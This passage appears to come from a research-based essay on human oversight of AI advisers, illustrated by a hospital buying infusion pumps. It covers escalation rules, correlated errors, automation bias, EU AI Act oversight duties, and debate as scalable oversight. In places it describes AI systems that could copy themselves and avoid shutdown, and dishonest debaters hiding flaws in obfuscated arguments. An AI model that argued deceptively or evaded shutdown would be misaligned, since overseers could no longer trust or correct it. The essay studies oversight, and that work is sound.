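Suppose there is a 40% chance that the critic is right about the licence. Without checking, A is worth 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 7 = 8.2 on average, so she buys A. If she checks first, she gets A at 9 with probability 0.6 and B at 8 with probability 0.4, which averages 8.6. The check is worth 0.4 points, minus the time it takes. Checking the milder objection is worth nothing, however likely the objection is to be true.

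The calculation needs the offers that the selection rule has already discarded. If the decision maker sees only A, C and D, she can't switch to B when the objection turns out to be true. An unresolved objection can be a reason to keep an option that otherwise adds nothing, so a system should resolve serious objections before it fixes the option set.

Two objections can also change the ranking together when neither would alone. If each would take 0.6 off A's cost score, either one alone leaves A at 8.4, still ahead of B, but both together lower it to 7.8, behind B. A system that tested objections one at a time would discard both.

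A related method is to look for questions whose answers would bring two sides of a dispute closer together. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). It recruited 22 forecasters and experts, half of them worried that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and half sceptical. They spent eight weeks discussing their reasons and looking for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their forecasts. To evaluate a crux, you ask each side for its forecast under every possible answer, then compare the gap they expect to remain between their forecasts with the current gap.

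The two sides were about 20 percentage points apart. One of the best short-term cruxes was whether independent evaluators would find, by 2030, that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The researchers expected the answer to close only about one point of the gap. Most of the disagreement came from longer-term expectations and general views of the world that no early evidence would settle.

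A hospital can find cruxes with much less work by asking each adviser in the pump purchase which repair rate for supplier A would change its recommendation. If the two who favour A would switch at five faults per hundred pumps, someone should look up A's actual repair rate before the head of procurement decides. If no repair rate would change their minds, the advisers may be giving price and reliability different weights. Facts can't settle that difference, so she should see both options and decide which matters more. An adviser's answer is only a prediction of what would change its recommendation, but the system can test it by giving the adviser each possible repair rate in turn.

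### When a model makes the selection

These formulas need scores and probabilities, which Jovine and colleagues get from a language model given a written description of what the person wants. In one version of their method, LISTEN, the model turns the description into a weight for each criterion. A program scores every option with those weights, the model reads the top-scoring option and adjusts the weights, and the cycle repeats. This works poorly when the person has firm limits, such as a maximum budget, that a weighted sum can't express. It performed much better when the researchers removed such limits from a request for headphones.

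The other version is a tournament, a format that some research systems also use to rank hypotheses. The model picks a winner from each of several random batches, then chooses among the winners. Both versions tended to do better than giving the model the whole list at once. But with 24 batches of 32, each of the 4,938 exam timetables has only about a 14% chance of entering a batch.

For each task, Jovine and colleagues judged the results against the rankings of one expert, who had also written the description. When four other people used the same description to choose, many of their first choices were not on the expert's list. A paragraph of instructions can evidently fit many different preferences, so Jovine and colleagues suggest returning a set of options that covers them.

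The easiest method is to give a model the whole list, but its choices become less accurate as the list grows. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (Lin, Seth and colleagues, 2026) tested models on questions with one right answer among 5 to 640 options. On medical diagnosis, GPT-5.4 was right 98.5% of the time with five options, 77.5% with 160 and 49% with 640. Three smaller open models fell below 10% at 640. Random guessing among 640 options would be right less than 0.2% of the time, so GPT-5.4 still did far better than chance, and newer models may do better. But a hospital that tested its selecting model on five proposals would learn little about how well it chooses among 160.

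The amount of text doesn't fully explain the decline. When Lin and colleagues added thousands of words of irrelevant text without adding options, accuracy changed little on one task and fell by a few percentage points on another. Asking the model to reason step by step raised its scores, but they still fell as the list grew.

The models also favoured options near the start. With 160 options in the diagnosis task and the right answers spread evenly through the list, the three open models made 46% to 81% of their choices from the first fifth. Numbering the options backwards didn't remove the preference, so it came from the options' order rather than their numbers. Lin and colleagues also inserted the right answer at different points in a list. The later it came, the less often it replaced the wrong answer the model had favoured without it.

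The order in which advisers submit their proposals could therefore determine which ones the head of procurement sees. Lin and colleagues tried two remedies. One splits the list into small groups and compares the winners in later rounds. Unlike LISTEN's tournament, it includes every option in the first round. The other shuffles the list several times and combines the choices. With 160 options, each remedy raised the accuracy of a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, by about 20 percentage points on two tasks. Both require extra calls to the model, and both still produce a single winner. To fill an option set, the system would have to keep several finalists and check that they aren't all versions of the same offer.

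## Using disagreement to decide which cases reach a person

A hospital places thousands of orders a year, and its head of procurement can study only some of them. An escalation rule sends her the orders on which the advisers disagree or a critic objects, and passes the rest with a light review, perhaps a glance at the supplier and the total. *When Models Disagree* (2026) describes a similar way to analyse comments from the public. Four language models label each comment, and people concentrate on those the models label differently. The method also sorts disagreements by kind, such as a split between two themes or a dispute about the writer's stance, so the person knows what to settle.

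Anyone who uses such a rule should report both the share of cases that pass without reaching a person and the error rate among those cases. The share shows how much work the rule saves, and a computer can calculate it. The error rate is harder to measure because nobody has looked closely at the cases that passed. Both are needed because a rule could save the most work by passing every case, or avoid passing any mistakes by escalating every case.

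### A shorter queue with more mistakes

Suppose 1,000 orders each need a yes or a no, and each of three advisers is right 90% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three are right on 729 orders (0.9³ × 1,000) and all three are wrong on 1 (0.1³ × 1,000). They disagree on the other 270, which go to the head of procurement.

Now suppose all three make the same mistake on 50 of the orders. Each adviser still makes 100 mistakes, so each makes another 50 among the remaining 950 orders, a rate of 5.3%. If these other mistakes are independent, all three are right on 950 × 0.947³ orders, or about 808. They disagree on about 142.

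| | Independent errors | Same mistake on 5% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Cases escalated | 270 | 142 |
| Cases passed | 730 | 858 |
| Wrong cases passed | 1 | 50 |
| Error rate among passed cases | 0.1% | 5.8% |
| Error rate of the majority in escalated cases | 10% | 5.3% |

The second panel produces a queue almost half as long but lets through 50 times as many wrong orders. A manager who looked only at the workload would think the second panel was better.

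The last row shows that few of the second panel's errors lead to disagreement. With independent errors, a plain majority vote would get 28 orders wrong, and 27 of them are in the queue, where the head of procurement can correct them. With shared errors, the vote would get about 58 wrong, and only 7 or 8 are in the queue. The second panel's vote is slightly more likely to be wrong when all three advisers agree than when two outvote the third.

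A larger panel does not catch mistakes that all its advisers share. With seven independent advisers of the same accuracy, at least one dissents on 522 orders. If the hospital escalates only when at least two dissent, 150 orders reach the head of procurement and almost no wrong ones pass without review. But if all seven make the same 50 mistakes, those orders pass under either rule. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) reports a similar limit for models that grade text. Where the models' shared view differed from the human one, averaging more models of the same cohort only brought the grade closer to the shared view.

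The 5% in this example is invented but not extreme, since Kohli's nine judges were wrong in 9% of their unanimous cases. *To Facilitate or Not to Facilitate* (2026) compared how people and language models would moderate online discussions, and found 36 comments on which no person agreed with the models' majority. About two thirds or more of the models agreed on each of these comments, so a rule that passed cases without human review when about two thirds of the models agreed would have passed all 36.

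Whether a given error rate is acceptable depends on costs. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) applies this idea to content moderation, where a system estimates the chance that a model's label is right and sends the case to a person if the chance is too low. The threshold depends on the cost of an undetected mistake and the cost of a review. If the reviewer always catches the mistake, a review is worthwhile when:

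chance of a mistake × cost of an undetected mistake > cost of a review

Suppose a wrong order costs the hospital $1,000 and a review costs $30. A review pays for itself if the chance of a mistake is above 3%. If the advisers' errors are independent, the chance that a unanimous order is wrong is far below 3%, and the order should pass without review. If the advisers share errors, the chance is above 3%, so someone should review every unanimous order, and the escalation rule saves no work. The hospital can't tell which is true without checking some of the orders that pass.

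### Asking a second person instead of showing advice

In the hybrid confirmation tree, a person and an AI independently answer a yes-or-no question about every case. If they agree, their answer is final. If they disagree, a second person breaks the tie.

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, compared the tree with showing one person the AI's advice. They reused ten data sets from earlier experiments, containing 41,809 judgments by 1,229 people on 3,220 cases. For each case, they combined the AI's answer with every pair of people who had answered without advice and calculated how often the tree would have been right. They compared this with how often people who saw the advice were right.

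| Task | AI alone | Tree's gain over advice, in percentage points | 95% range | Cases needing a second person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 87% | 6.7 | 3.0 to 10.3 | 49% |
| Criminal rearrest | 67% | 5.8 | 4.6 to 7.1 | 38% |
| Skin cancer, 20 dermatologists | 83% | 4.7 | −3.3 to 12.1 | 35% |
| Deepfake videos | 78% | 4.6 | 1.1 to 7.8 | 42% |
| Skin cancer, 109 dermatologists | 80% | 3.3 | 1.0 to 5.7 | 33% |
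| True and false headlines | 52% | 3.0 | −4.2 to 9.9 | 48% |
| Colonoscopy, experts | 79% | 2.2 | 0.9 to 3.5 | 20% |
| Tone of book reviews | 84% | 2.2 | 1.0 to 3.4 | 22% |
| Colonoscopy, non-experts | 79% | 1.1 | −0.1 to 2.5 | 25% |
| Tone of beer reviews | 84% | 0.3 | −1.7 to 2.3 | 30% |

The tree did better on all ten, and by 4.45 points overall, although four of the ranges include zero.

The gain comes from how each arrangement settles disagreements. In an average 1,000 cases, only the AI was right in about 210 and only the first person was right in about 130. People who saw the advice adopted it in only 34% of the cases where only the AI was right, and kept their own answer in 80% of the cases where only they were right. The second person in the tree gave the right answer in 71% of the cases where only the AI was right and 47% of the cases where only the first person was right. In these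 disputed cases, advice therefore led to about 71 + 104 = 175 right answers, and the tree to 149 + 61 = 210. The difference of 35 in 1,000 is a little below the measured gain.

People who saw the AI's advice mostly kept their own answer, whether the AI was right or wrong. Berger and colleagues identify two weaknesses: people couldn't tell good advice from bad well enough, and they took too little advice from AIs that were usually more accurate than they were. With the tree, nobody has to judge the AI's advice, so people only have to be good at the task itself.

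That requirement is also the tree's main weakness. If people are right with probability h, the AI with probability a, and all their errors are independent, the tree is right with probability:

ha + h²(1 − a) + (1 − h)ah

With h and a both at 0.8, this accuracy is 90%. For the hotel reviews, where people were right 51% of the time and the AI 87%, it is about 70%, far below that of the AI alone. When Berger and colleagues examined experiments in which the AI also explained its advice, the tree was more accurate in 11 of 16 comparisons and less accurate in three. All three were on the hotel reviews, where the second person was little better than chance.

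The tree's advantage over advice also depends on who the second person is. For the weakest third of participants, the tree was 17 points more accurate than advice when one of the strongest third broke the tie, but 1 point less accurate when another of the weakest third did. A hospital could have junior staff give the first answer and reserve its most experienced people for disputed cases.

In this comparison, the tree can call on two people while the advised person works alone, so some of the tree's gain may come from the extra opinion rather than from keeping the first answer independent. An earlier paper, *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), compared the tree with a majority vote of three people. On six data sets, the tree was up to 10 points more accurate than this vote and needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgments. The paper's calculations also show that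 the tree can't beat both the human vote and the AI when people and the AI make nearly identical decisions.

Both papers calculate what pairs of people would have decided, without having anyone actually work in a tree. In practice, the second person would know that the case was disputed, which might make her more careful. The first person might try less hard because someone else could correct a mistake.

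The two reporting numbers can also be estimated for the tree. The AI was wrong in 23% of cases, and the first person disagreed with its wrong answer in 13% of cases, so the two agreed on a wrong answer in roughly 10%. That is about 15% of the cases that passed without a second person. Most of these mistakes would remain if the person were shown the AI's answer as advice, since people rarely abandon an answer that the AI confirms. But a hospital that treated agreement between a buyer and an AI as proof that the answer was right would be wrong about one time in seven on tasks like these.

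### What a sign-off needs

Escalating cases to the head of procurement protects the hospital only if she judges them herself. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and discount evidence against it, can lead her to approve recommendations without really examining them.

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. The experts did better overall with the AI, but in about 7% of cases they abandoned a correct judgment after seeing a wrong AI estimate. An earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, summarised in *Augmentation or erosion?*, found a much larger effect. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all right, which gave them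 a reason to trust the rest. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

These radiologists gave in to the machine, while many people in Berger's data ignored it. This may be because people defend an answer they have already given but readily adopt one when they have none. The head of procurement should in any case write down her own choice before she sees the panel's. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends this order, along with a written reason whether the reviewer agrees or disagrees with the system.

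The reviewer needs enough time for each case. If the 1,000 orders arrive in one week and a careful review takes ten minutes, the 270 escalated orders take 45 hours. If she has 15 hours, she can spend three minutes and 20 seconds on each. Rosbach and colleagues found that time pressure did not make people abandon right judgments for wrong advice more often, but their errors were larger when they did. People defer more when an output is harder to check, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. An escalated order should therefore arrive with the disputed fact and its source, such as the page of the bid that gives the tubing price. If the queue is still too long, the hospital has to add reviewers or openly raise the threshold for escalation, because otherwise the reviewer will in effect raise it herself by reading less.

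Refusing should take no more work than approving. A form that lets people approve an order with one click but makes them write a paragraph to refuse it will encourage them to approve. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants checked an AI's labels. They corrected fewer wrong labels when a correction took extra effort. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) adds that participants who were more sceptical of AI were more accurate because they overlooked fewer of its errors.

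The reviewer also needs the authority to reject every option or wait for more evidence. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* warns against measuring reviewers by the number of cases they finish, because overriding the system then harms their careers. Explanations do not replace time and authority. *From model failure to system harm* cites a randomised study of 457 clinicians whose diagnoses became less accurate, by 11.3 percentage points, when they used an AI with a systematic bias. Showing them image-based explanations of the AI's output did not significantly reduce that loss.

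When she overrules an objection, the system should record the objection, her reason and, later, the outcome. Suppose she overrules the critic that warned about the tubing, and two years later the hospital spends twice its tubing budget. Without the record, nobody would connect the overspending with the warning. One case proves little, but if 20 of the critic's 50 overruled cost objections turn out to be right, she should give that critic more weight.

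The last safeguard is a random check of unanimous cases, the only part of the procedure that can reveal shared mistakes. If a share e of the passed orders is wrong, the chance that n checks find at least one mistake is about:

1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

Fifty checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one mistake at the second panel's 5.8% error rate, but only about a 7% chance at the first panel's 0.1%. If 50 checks find nothing, the hospital can be fairly confident that the error rate is below 6%. To be equally confident that it is below 1%, the hospital needs about 300 checks with no mistakes. The checker must decide each case without seeing the panel's answer, or automation bias will cause her to miss mistakes.

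Random checks would also put a few ordinary orders in the queue, letting the head of procurement practise on complete cases. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that overseeing automated systems wears down the skills that oversight requires, and leaves people least prepared for the rare events where they are most needed. The hospital should keep measuring how she responds to advice, because habits change. Stevenson (2018) found that judges in Kentucky changed their decisions in response to a risk tool's recommendations, then gradually returned to their earlier habits.

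### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The current text of the EU's AI Act, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires providers to design the systems it classifies as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively. The people in charge must be able, in proportion to the risks, to understand the system's abilities and limits, "remain aware" of automation bias, interpret the system's output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system.

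Awareness is a weak requirement, because the experts in these experiments followed wrong advice on tasks they knew well. Article 14 sets no minimum time per case, no workload limit and no duty to check a random sample of unanimous decisions. The European Commission's *Article 26* fills some of the gap by requiring organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, but that minimum is too short for a decision whose result takes two years to appear.

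Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as faces. Nobody may act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with possible exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum. The hybrid confirmation tree, by contrast, needs a second person only when the first disagrees with the AI. Requiring two people to confirm prevents more false identifications but also rejects more correct ones.

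Most of these duties do not apply yet. The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, but a law described in the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* postponed them. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws regulate.

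## How many opinions to show, and in what form

When an order reaches the head of procurement, the hospital still has to choose what to show her. It could show her recommendations from one, three or five advisers, or only the evidence for and against each supplier, with no recommendation.

### One adviser, three or five

Tsuchiya and Baba ran the most direct test of panel size. They recruited 348 people on a Japanese crowdsourcing site, 260 of whom predicted incomes, reoffending or speed-dating choices with the help of one, three or five AI advisers. Each person worked on one task with one panel size, so the nine groups had only 26 to 32 members each. Before seeing any advice, participants were right 64% of the time on average.

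On the income task, people with three advisers were right 73.7% of the time, compared with 70.6% for people with one. People with three advisers also did better than people with one on the dating task, but panel size made no significant difference to predictions of reoffending. People with five advisers did not do significantly better than people with one on any task.

This doesn't show that five advisers are worse than three. On the dating task, the advantage of five advisers over one fell just short of statistical significance (chance alone would produce such a gap about 6% of the time), and groups of about 30 people are too small to establish a difference of a point or two. Participants with five advisers also had to read 250 explanations over 50 cases, compared with 50 for those with one adviser, in a session planned to last about 50 minutes. Each explanation came with a question to check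 that they had read it. Someone who makes one large purchase a year might get more out of five opinions than these participants did.

The advisers were decision trees, simple models that sort cases through a series of yes-or-no questions, rather than language models. GPT-4o only described in words the three features that had most influenced each prediction. With decision trees, the experimenters could choose advisers that were equally accurate but made different mistakes. A hospital can't count on having such advisers. Language models can also argue at length, so people may react to them differently.

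The other 88 participants saw three advisers with faces, names and a conversational tone. These human-like features did not significantly change accuracy or reliance, though people rated the advisers as more useful on the dating task.

### Unanimous and divided panels

The vote within the panel mattered more than its size. When participants had first disagreed with the panel's majority, they switched to its answer in these shares of cases:

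| Vote | Income | Reoffending | Dating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–0 | 84% | 56% | 63% |
| 2–1 | 44% | 28% | 35% |
| 5–0 | 88% | 67% | 65% |
| 4–1 | 74% | 38% | 42% |
| 3–2 | 30% | 21% | 28% |

People usually followed a unanimous panel, whether it was right or wrong. On the income task with three advisers, people who started with a wrong answer adopted a unanimous right one 90% of the time, and people who started with a right answer kept it against a unanimous wrong one only 21% of the time. When one adviser dissented, people adopted the majority's right answer 46% of the time and kept their own right answer against a wrong majority 60% of the time. Dissent made people less likely to follow the majority in both situations, but no better at telling a right majority from a wrong one. When they had first disagreed with the majority, they ended up right 57% of the time against a unanimous panel and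 51% against a divided one.

Tsuchiya and Baba conclude that a single dissenter eases the pressure to conform. The evidence for this is weaker in panels of five. On the reoffending and dating tasks, a 4–1 vote drew fewer people to the majority than a 5–0 vote did, but the drop on the income task could be chance. With a dissenter, people kept a right answer against a wrong majority more often on two tasks and less often on the third, but none of these changes was significant.

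Participants still became more accurate after reading a panel that split 4–1. After a 3–2 split, their accuracy did not change significantly on any task. On the income task, their confidence fell from 3.8 to 3.2 on a 0–6 scale. If the advisers' errors are independent, a 3–2 majority is no more reliable than a single adviser, so reading five explanations gave these participants no more information than reading one.

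The splits arose because the trees agreed on some profiles and not on others; the experimenters did not assign them. On the income task, people's first answers were already more accurate on the profiles where the trees agreed. Comparing 3–0 with 2–1 votes therefore also means comparing different cases. To isolate the effect of dissent, an experimenter would have to show the same profile to two groups and give only one of them a dissenter.

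It is also unclear why people followed the majority. Some may have felt pressure to agree, and others may have treated the vote as evidence. One participant wrote that "repeated similar opinions felt pressuring", while another described thinking in terms of a majority vote. Tsuchiya and Baba believe both happened. They correlated how often people switched with how much pressure they felt and how intelligent they thought the AI was. Three of the 18 correlations were significant, where about one would be expected by chance.

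A unanimous vote should be shown with a warning. Language models often make the same mistakes, so a hospital's panel of models will sometimes be unanimous and wrong, and the head of procurement will probably go along with it. If the hospital has checked a random sample of past unanimous cases, it can show the share that were wrong next to the vote.

### What a second opinion costs

In *Does More Advice Help?*, Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) studied what happens when people see a second opinion beside an AI's recommendation. Participants read film reviews of nearly 300 words and decided whether each was positive or negative. In the first experiment, with 428 people, some also saw another person's judgment of every review. This group followed the AI less often than the others, both when it was wrong and when it was right. Their accuracy was not significantly different, but they took longer and were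 more confident in their correct answers. In a second experiment, with 516 people, the results were similar when the experimenters told participants that the second opinion came from another AI.

Lu and colleagues traced the problem to second opinions that contradicted the AI when it was right. These can be common. Suppose the AI and the second adviser are each right 80% of the time on questions with two answers, and their errors are independent. In 100 cases, the second adviser contradicts the AI 16 times when the AI is wrong (0.2 × 0.8) and 16 times when it is right (0.8 × 0.2). The second adviser contradicts 80% of the bad advice and only 20% of the good, but there is four times as much good advice. If the AI is right 90% of the time and the second adviser 70%, the second adviser contradicts the AI 27 times when it is right and only 7 times when it is wrong. A reader who becomes more sceptical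 at every disagreement will then lose more right answers than she gains.

In their third experiment, with 336 people, Lu and colleagues let participants request a second opinion. Across everyone who had this option, the trade-off remained. Those who requested an opinion at least once followed wrong advice less often without rejecting more right advice, but only when the second adviser agreed with the AI relatively often. The experimenters compared them with similar participants who never saw a second opinion, but people who chose to ask may still have been more careful.

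### Advice in the reader's own terms

An opposing opinion may be more welcome if it appeals to what the reader cares about. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, measured the values of 121 people with a questionnaire and then showed them eight everyday dilemmas. In one, you can go to your friend Maya's birthday party or stay at home and prepare for a presentation at work. For a participant who valued caring for others above achievement, the three AI advisers replied as follows:

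- Go to the party, because being there shows Maya that you care.
- Go to the party, because it will strengthen your reputation.
- Stay at home, because caring for Maya also means not overextending yourself.

Participants chose which adviser they would ask about a similar decision. 40% of the time, they chose the adviser that shared their reasons but recommended the other option. They chose the one that matched both their reasons and their decision 31% of the time, and the one that matched only their decision 29% of the time.

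Part of this result may reflect a preference for the other option rather than for shared reasons. Only one of the three advisers recommended that option, and "their decision" was predicted from the questionnaire, not stated by participants. Someone who valued caring most but wanted to stay at home therefore had only one adviser who recommended staying. The other two split the remaining 60%. An adviser that recommended the other option for the other reasons would have helped to separate the two preferences.

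The preference also weakened when Park and colleagues asked which adviser people would use for new tasks. It shifted by 12.9 percentage points towards the adviser that matched both reasons and decision, and no adviser was clearly ahead. Participants could now refuse all three advisers, and did so 12% of the time when the adviser would only be consulted and 38% of the time when it would act for them.

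The experiment suggests presenting a rival option in terms of what the decision-maker already values, though it did not measure whether anyone made better decisions. If the head of procurement cares most about patient safety and leans towards supplier B, an adviser arguing for A could start from safety too, for example by pointing out that A's lower price would pay for spare pumps.

### Evidence without a recommendation

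Miller would go further and often leave out the recommendation. In his proposal, the tool removes unlikely options, the person picks one of the rest to examine, and the tool lists the evidence for and against it. The person can then examine another option or decide. In his example, a doctor looks at a skin lesion that could belong to any of seven categories, and the tool highlights three. If the doctor picks basal cell carcinoma, a skin cancer, the tool lists the lesion's location on the back and occasional bleeding as evidence for that diagnosis, and its asymmetric shape and itchiness as evidence against it.

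Miller bases his argument on research into how experts decide, which found that they use intuition to narrow the options to a few and then look for evidence about each. He argues that a single recommendation disrupts this process. He cites a 2003 study of trainee anaesthetists, in which those who fixed on one diagnosis did badly and those who kept an open mind about every diagnosis did not do much better. The trainees who did best quickly formed a hypothesis and then looked for evidence against it.

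Miller admits that people who ignore an AI's explanations may ignore its evidence too, and that his method probably takes more mental effort. He recommends it for infrequent decisions with serious consequences, which would include buying infusion pumps.

To build such a display, a designer has to measure how strongly each fact supports each option. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, use the weight of evidence. For a hypothesis h and a fact x, it is:

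weight = log [P(x if h is true) / P(x if h is false)]

A positive weight supports the hypothesis, and a negative one counts against it. Suppose h is that supplier A will deliver late. Two other hospitals have complained about A's deliveries. Such complaints exist for 60% of suppliers that go on to deliver late but only 20% of the others, so the weight is log 3, or 1.10. A also has the pumps in stock, which is true of 25% of late suppliers and 50% of punctual ones, so the weight is log 0.5, or −0.69. The weights add up to 0.41, so the two facts together multiply the odds of late delivery by 1.5.

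If one supplier in four delivers late, the odds of late delivery rise from 1:3 to 1:2, and the probability from 25% to 33%. The evidence favours late delivery, but punctual delivery is still twice as likely. A display that shows only the weights leaves out the starting probability and could mislead the head of procurement. Adding up the weights also assumes that the facts are independent once you know whether h is true. If both hospitals' complaints stemmed from the same strike at the supplier's warehouse and the designer gave each complaint its own weight, the sum would count the strike twice.

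### Two experiments with different results

Le and colleagues asked 302 people to judge whether houses had a low, medium or high price. Each participant saw six facts about each of 12 houses, such as its age and location, and divided 100 points among the three prices according to how likely each seemed. One group saw a model's recommendation and the evidence on that price. A second group saw only that evidence. The third saw the evidence for and against all three prices, without a recommendation.

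| What people saw | Chose the model's answer when it was wrong | Rejected it when it was right | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and its evidence | 74% | 18% | 0.29 |
| Evidence on the hidden recommendation | 54% | 41% | 0.30 |
| Evidence on every price | 53% | 24% | 0.27 |

The Brier score is the average squared gap between the likelihood a person states and the outcome (1 if it happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower is better. People who saw evidence on every price scored best and took no longer than the others. In a separate study, 95 people explained their choices. Those who saw evidence on every price used the evidence more often than the other groups did, and some noticed when two prices had similar support.

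But the experimenters had picked houses so that the model was wrong on 6 of the 12, far more often than a hospital would tolerate. When people saw evidence on every price instead of a recommendation, they chose the model's answer about 21 percentage points less often when it was wrong and about 7 points less often when it was right. If these rates held for other models, a recommendation would produce more right answers than the evidence display once the model was right more than about 76% of the time. If anything, that threshold is too high, because it counts everyone who rejected a wrong answer as having found the right one.

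Good presentation also can't make up for bad evidence. One house had a high price, but all the evidence shown on a medium price was favourable, and there was strong evidence against a high price. In the study with written explanations, every participant who saw this display chose medium.

Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, obtained a less encouraging result. In this experiment, 375 people in Germany read 20 facts about each of four people and estimated the chance that each earned more than the median income. Five groups received different kinds of help, and their average Brier scores were:

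| Help | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 0.173 |
| Evidence for and against, always visible | 0.185 |
| None | 0.200 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 |
| Evidence for and against, on request | 0.230 |

The group that had to request the evidence, whose setup was closest to Miller's proposal, had the worst average, but the differences among the groups were not significant. Its members could open the evidence for and against with separate buttons. Of the 91 members, 57 opened both for all four people, usually opening one within a few seconds of the other. Kornowicz considers this superficial engagement, though clicks don't measure how carefully someone reads.

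The two experiments conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Le and colleagues always displayed the evidence, so the closest comparison in the second experiment is between evidence alone and a recommendation with evidence. Evidence alone scored 0.016 better there, and 0.023 better in the house-price experiment. The spread of scores suggests that chance could easily produce a gap of either size in the second experiment, partly because each person made only four estimates. The second experiment therefore neither confirms nor rules out the benefit that Le and colleagues found.

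The quality of the model may also matter. The income model would have been right on 15 of the 20 people from whom the experimenter drew each set of four. That is 75%, close to the 76% at which neither display has an advantage on the house-price figures. The number of options also differed. When there are two, evidence against one is evidence for the other, so people can easily work out what the model would have recommended. With three suppliers, the head of procurement would learn more from seeing the evidence on each. She should see it without having to ask, since nothing in the experiment suggests that buttons help.

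### What the reader sees first

Everyone in Tsuchiya and Baba's panel experiment answered before seeing any advice, so it can't show how much the order of answer and advice matters. Le and colleagues summarise earlier studies that compared the two orders. People who saw the AI's answer first worked faster and felt more confident, but were also more likely to stick to it when it was wrong. Radiologists who gave their own answer first made less use of the AI, even when it was more accurate than they were. One study found no significant difference in accuracy between the two orders. Miller reports that similar methods slightly reduced over-reliance but did not significantly improve performance, and that participants liked them least.

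Asking for the person's own answer first makes most sense when she knows something the advisers don't, or when they are no more accurate than she is. A hospital's head of procurement, for example, may know which wards are short of trained staff. If the advisers are much more accurate, asking her first will do more harm than good, because she will be attached to her first answer.

The order of the advisers could also matter. If three advisers appear one after another, a 2–1 vote for supplier A can arrive as A, A, B or as B, A, A. In the first sequence, the decision-maker reads two arguments for A before anyone mentions B. Tsuchiya and Baba count both sequences as the same split.

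Park and colleagues showed all three replies side by side, shuffled their positions for each dilemma, and varied which colour stood for which adviser. Over many choices, this stops position or colour from favouring one adviser. Order can still bias a single choice, because the reader still reads one option first. For a purchase as important as the pumps, two people could read the proposals in opposite orders and compare their conclusions.

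For routine orders, the hospital can rotate the options and record their positions. If position has no effect, the first option should be chosen about 100 times over 300 orders with three options each, and would rarely be chosen more than 116 times by chance. If it is chosen 135 times, position is affecting the choices.

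## Two advisers arguing opposite sides before a human judge

If the head of procurement is given a page of evidence on each supplier, she has to find the weak points herself. In a debate, she acts as the judge while two advisers, each assigned to argue for one supplier, point out the weak points. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser defends an assigned answer to the judge, whether or not it is right.

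### Why a lie should be hard to defend

Irving and colleagues claimed that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If so, debate should lead judges to the truth. Suppose A's defender falsely says that the price includes the tubing. B's defender replies that page 14 of the bid lists tubing separately, and the judge only has to open page 14 to check. A's defender must then concede or invent a second claim, which gives B's defender something else to refute. If the second claim is that a later letter changed the price, B's defender can ask to see the letter.

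The same process can settle disputes that are too large for the judge to check in full. Suppose the advisers disagree about the cost of running A's pumps for ten years, which is the sum of 64 items. One says $1.2 million and the other says $1.5 million. Each must give a subtotal for the first 32 items and another for the last 32. Because their totals differ, their subtotals differ for at least one half, and they repeat the step with that half. After six steps they disagree about a single item, so the judge checks one invoice instead of 64. In general, n items take about log₂ n steps.

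This works only if the honest debater can find the flaw. A dishonest one may offer a long chain of reasoning with a wrong step that nobody can locate, which researchers call an obfuscated argument. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) add that people may know some truths only from experience with many examples. A buyer who has dealt with 200 suppliers may sense that A will be slow to repair its pumps, but be unable to prove it in checkable steps.

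The honest debater must also gain from exposing the flaw. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) warns that if the debaters each earn a reward when both answers look good, they benefit from ignoring each other's errors. Debates therefore normally have one winner and one loser.

Even then, the judge has to recognise a good refutation. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, examined 12 logical reasoning debates in which the judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, had chosen the wrong side. In 11 of them, the judge had made a logical error. The losing debater had often pointed out the flaw in the winner's argument, but the judge had failed to use it.

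### Early results and hidden texts

In the first tests with people, run by Parrish and colleagues in 2022, neither one nor two turns of debate helped participants answer hard questions about long texts.

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) allowed longer exchanges. They used science fiction stories, about 27,700 characters long, that only the debaters could read. Each debater defended one of two answers to a question about the story and could show the judge short excerpts, which the software marked as exact quotations. The judge asked questions, gave a probability for each answer and decided when to end the debate. Most of the 19 participants belonged to New York University's debate team.

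Judges were right in 84% of the debates and 74% of the consultancies, a difference that would arise by chance about 4% of the time. Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with 4.0. When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, debate had no advantage, with judges right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies.

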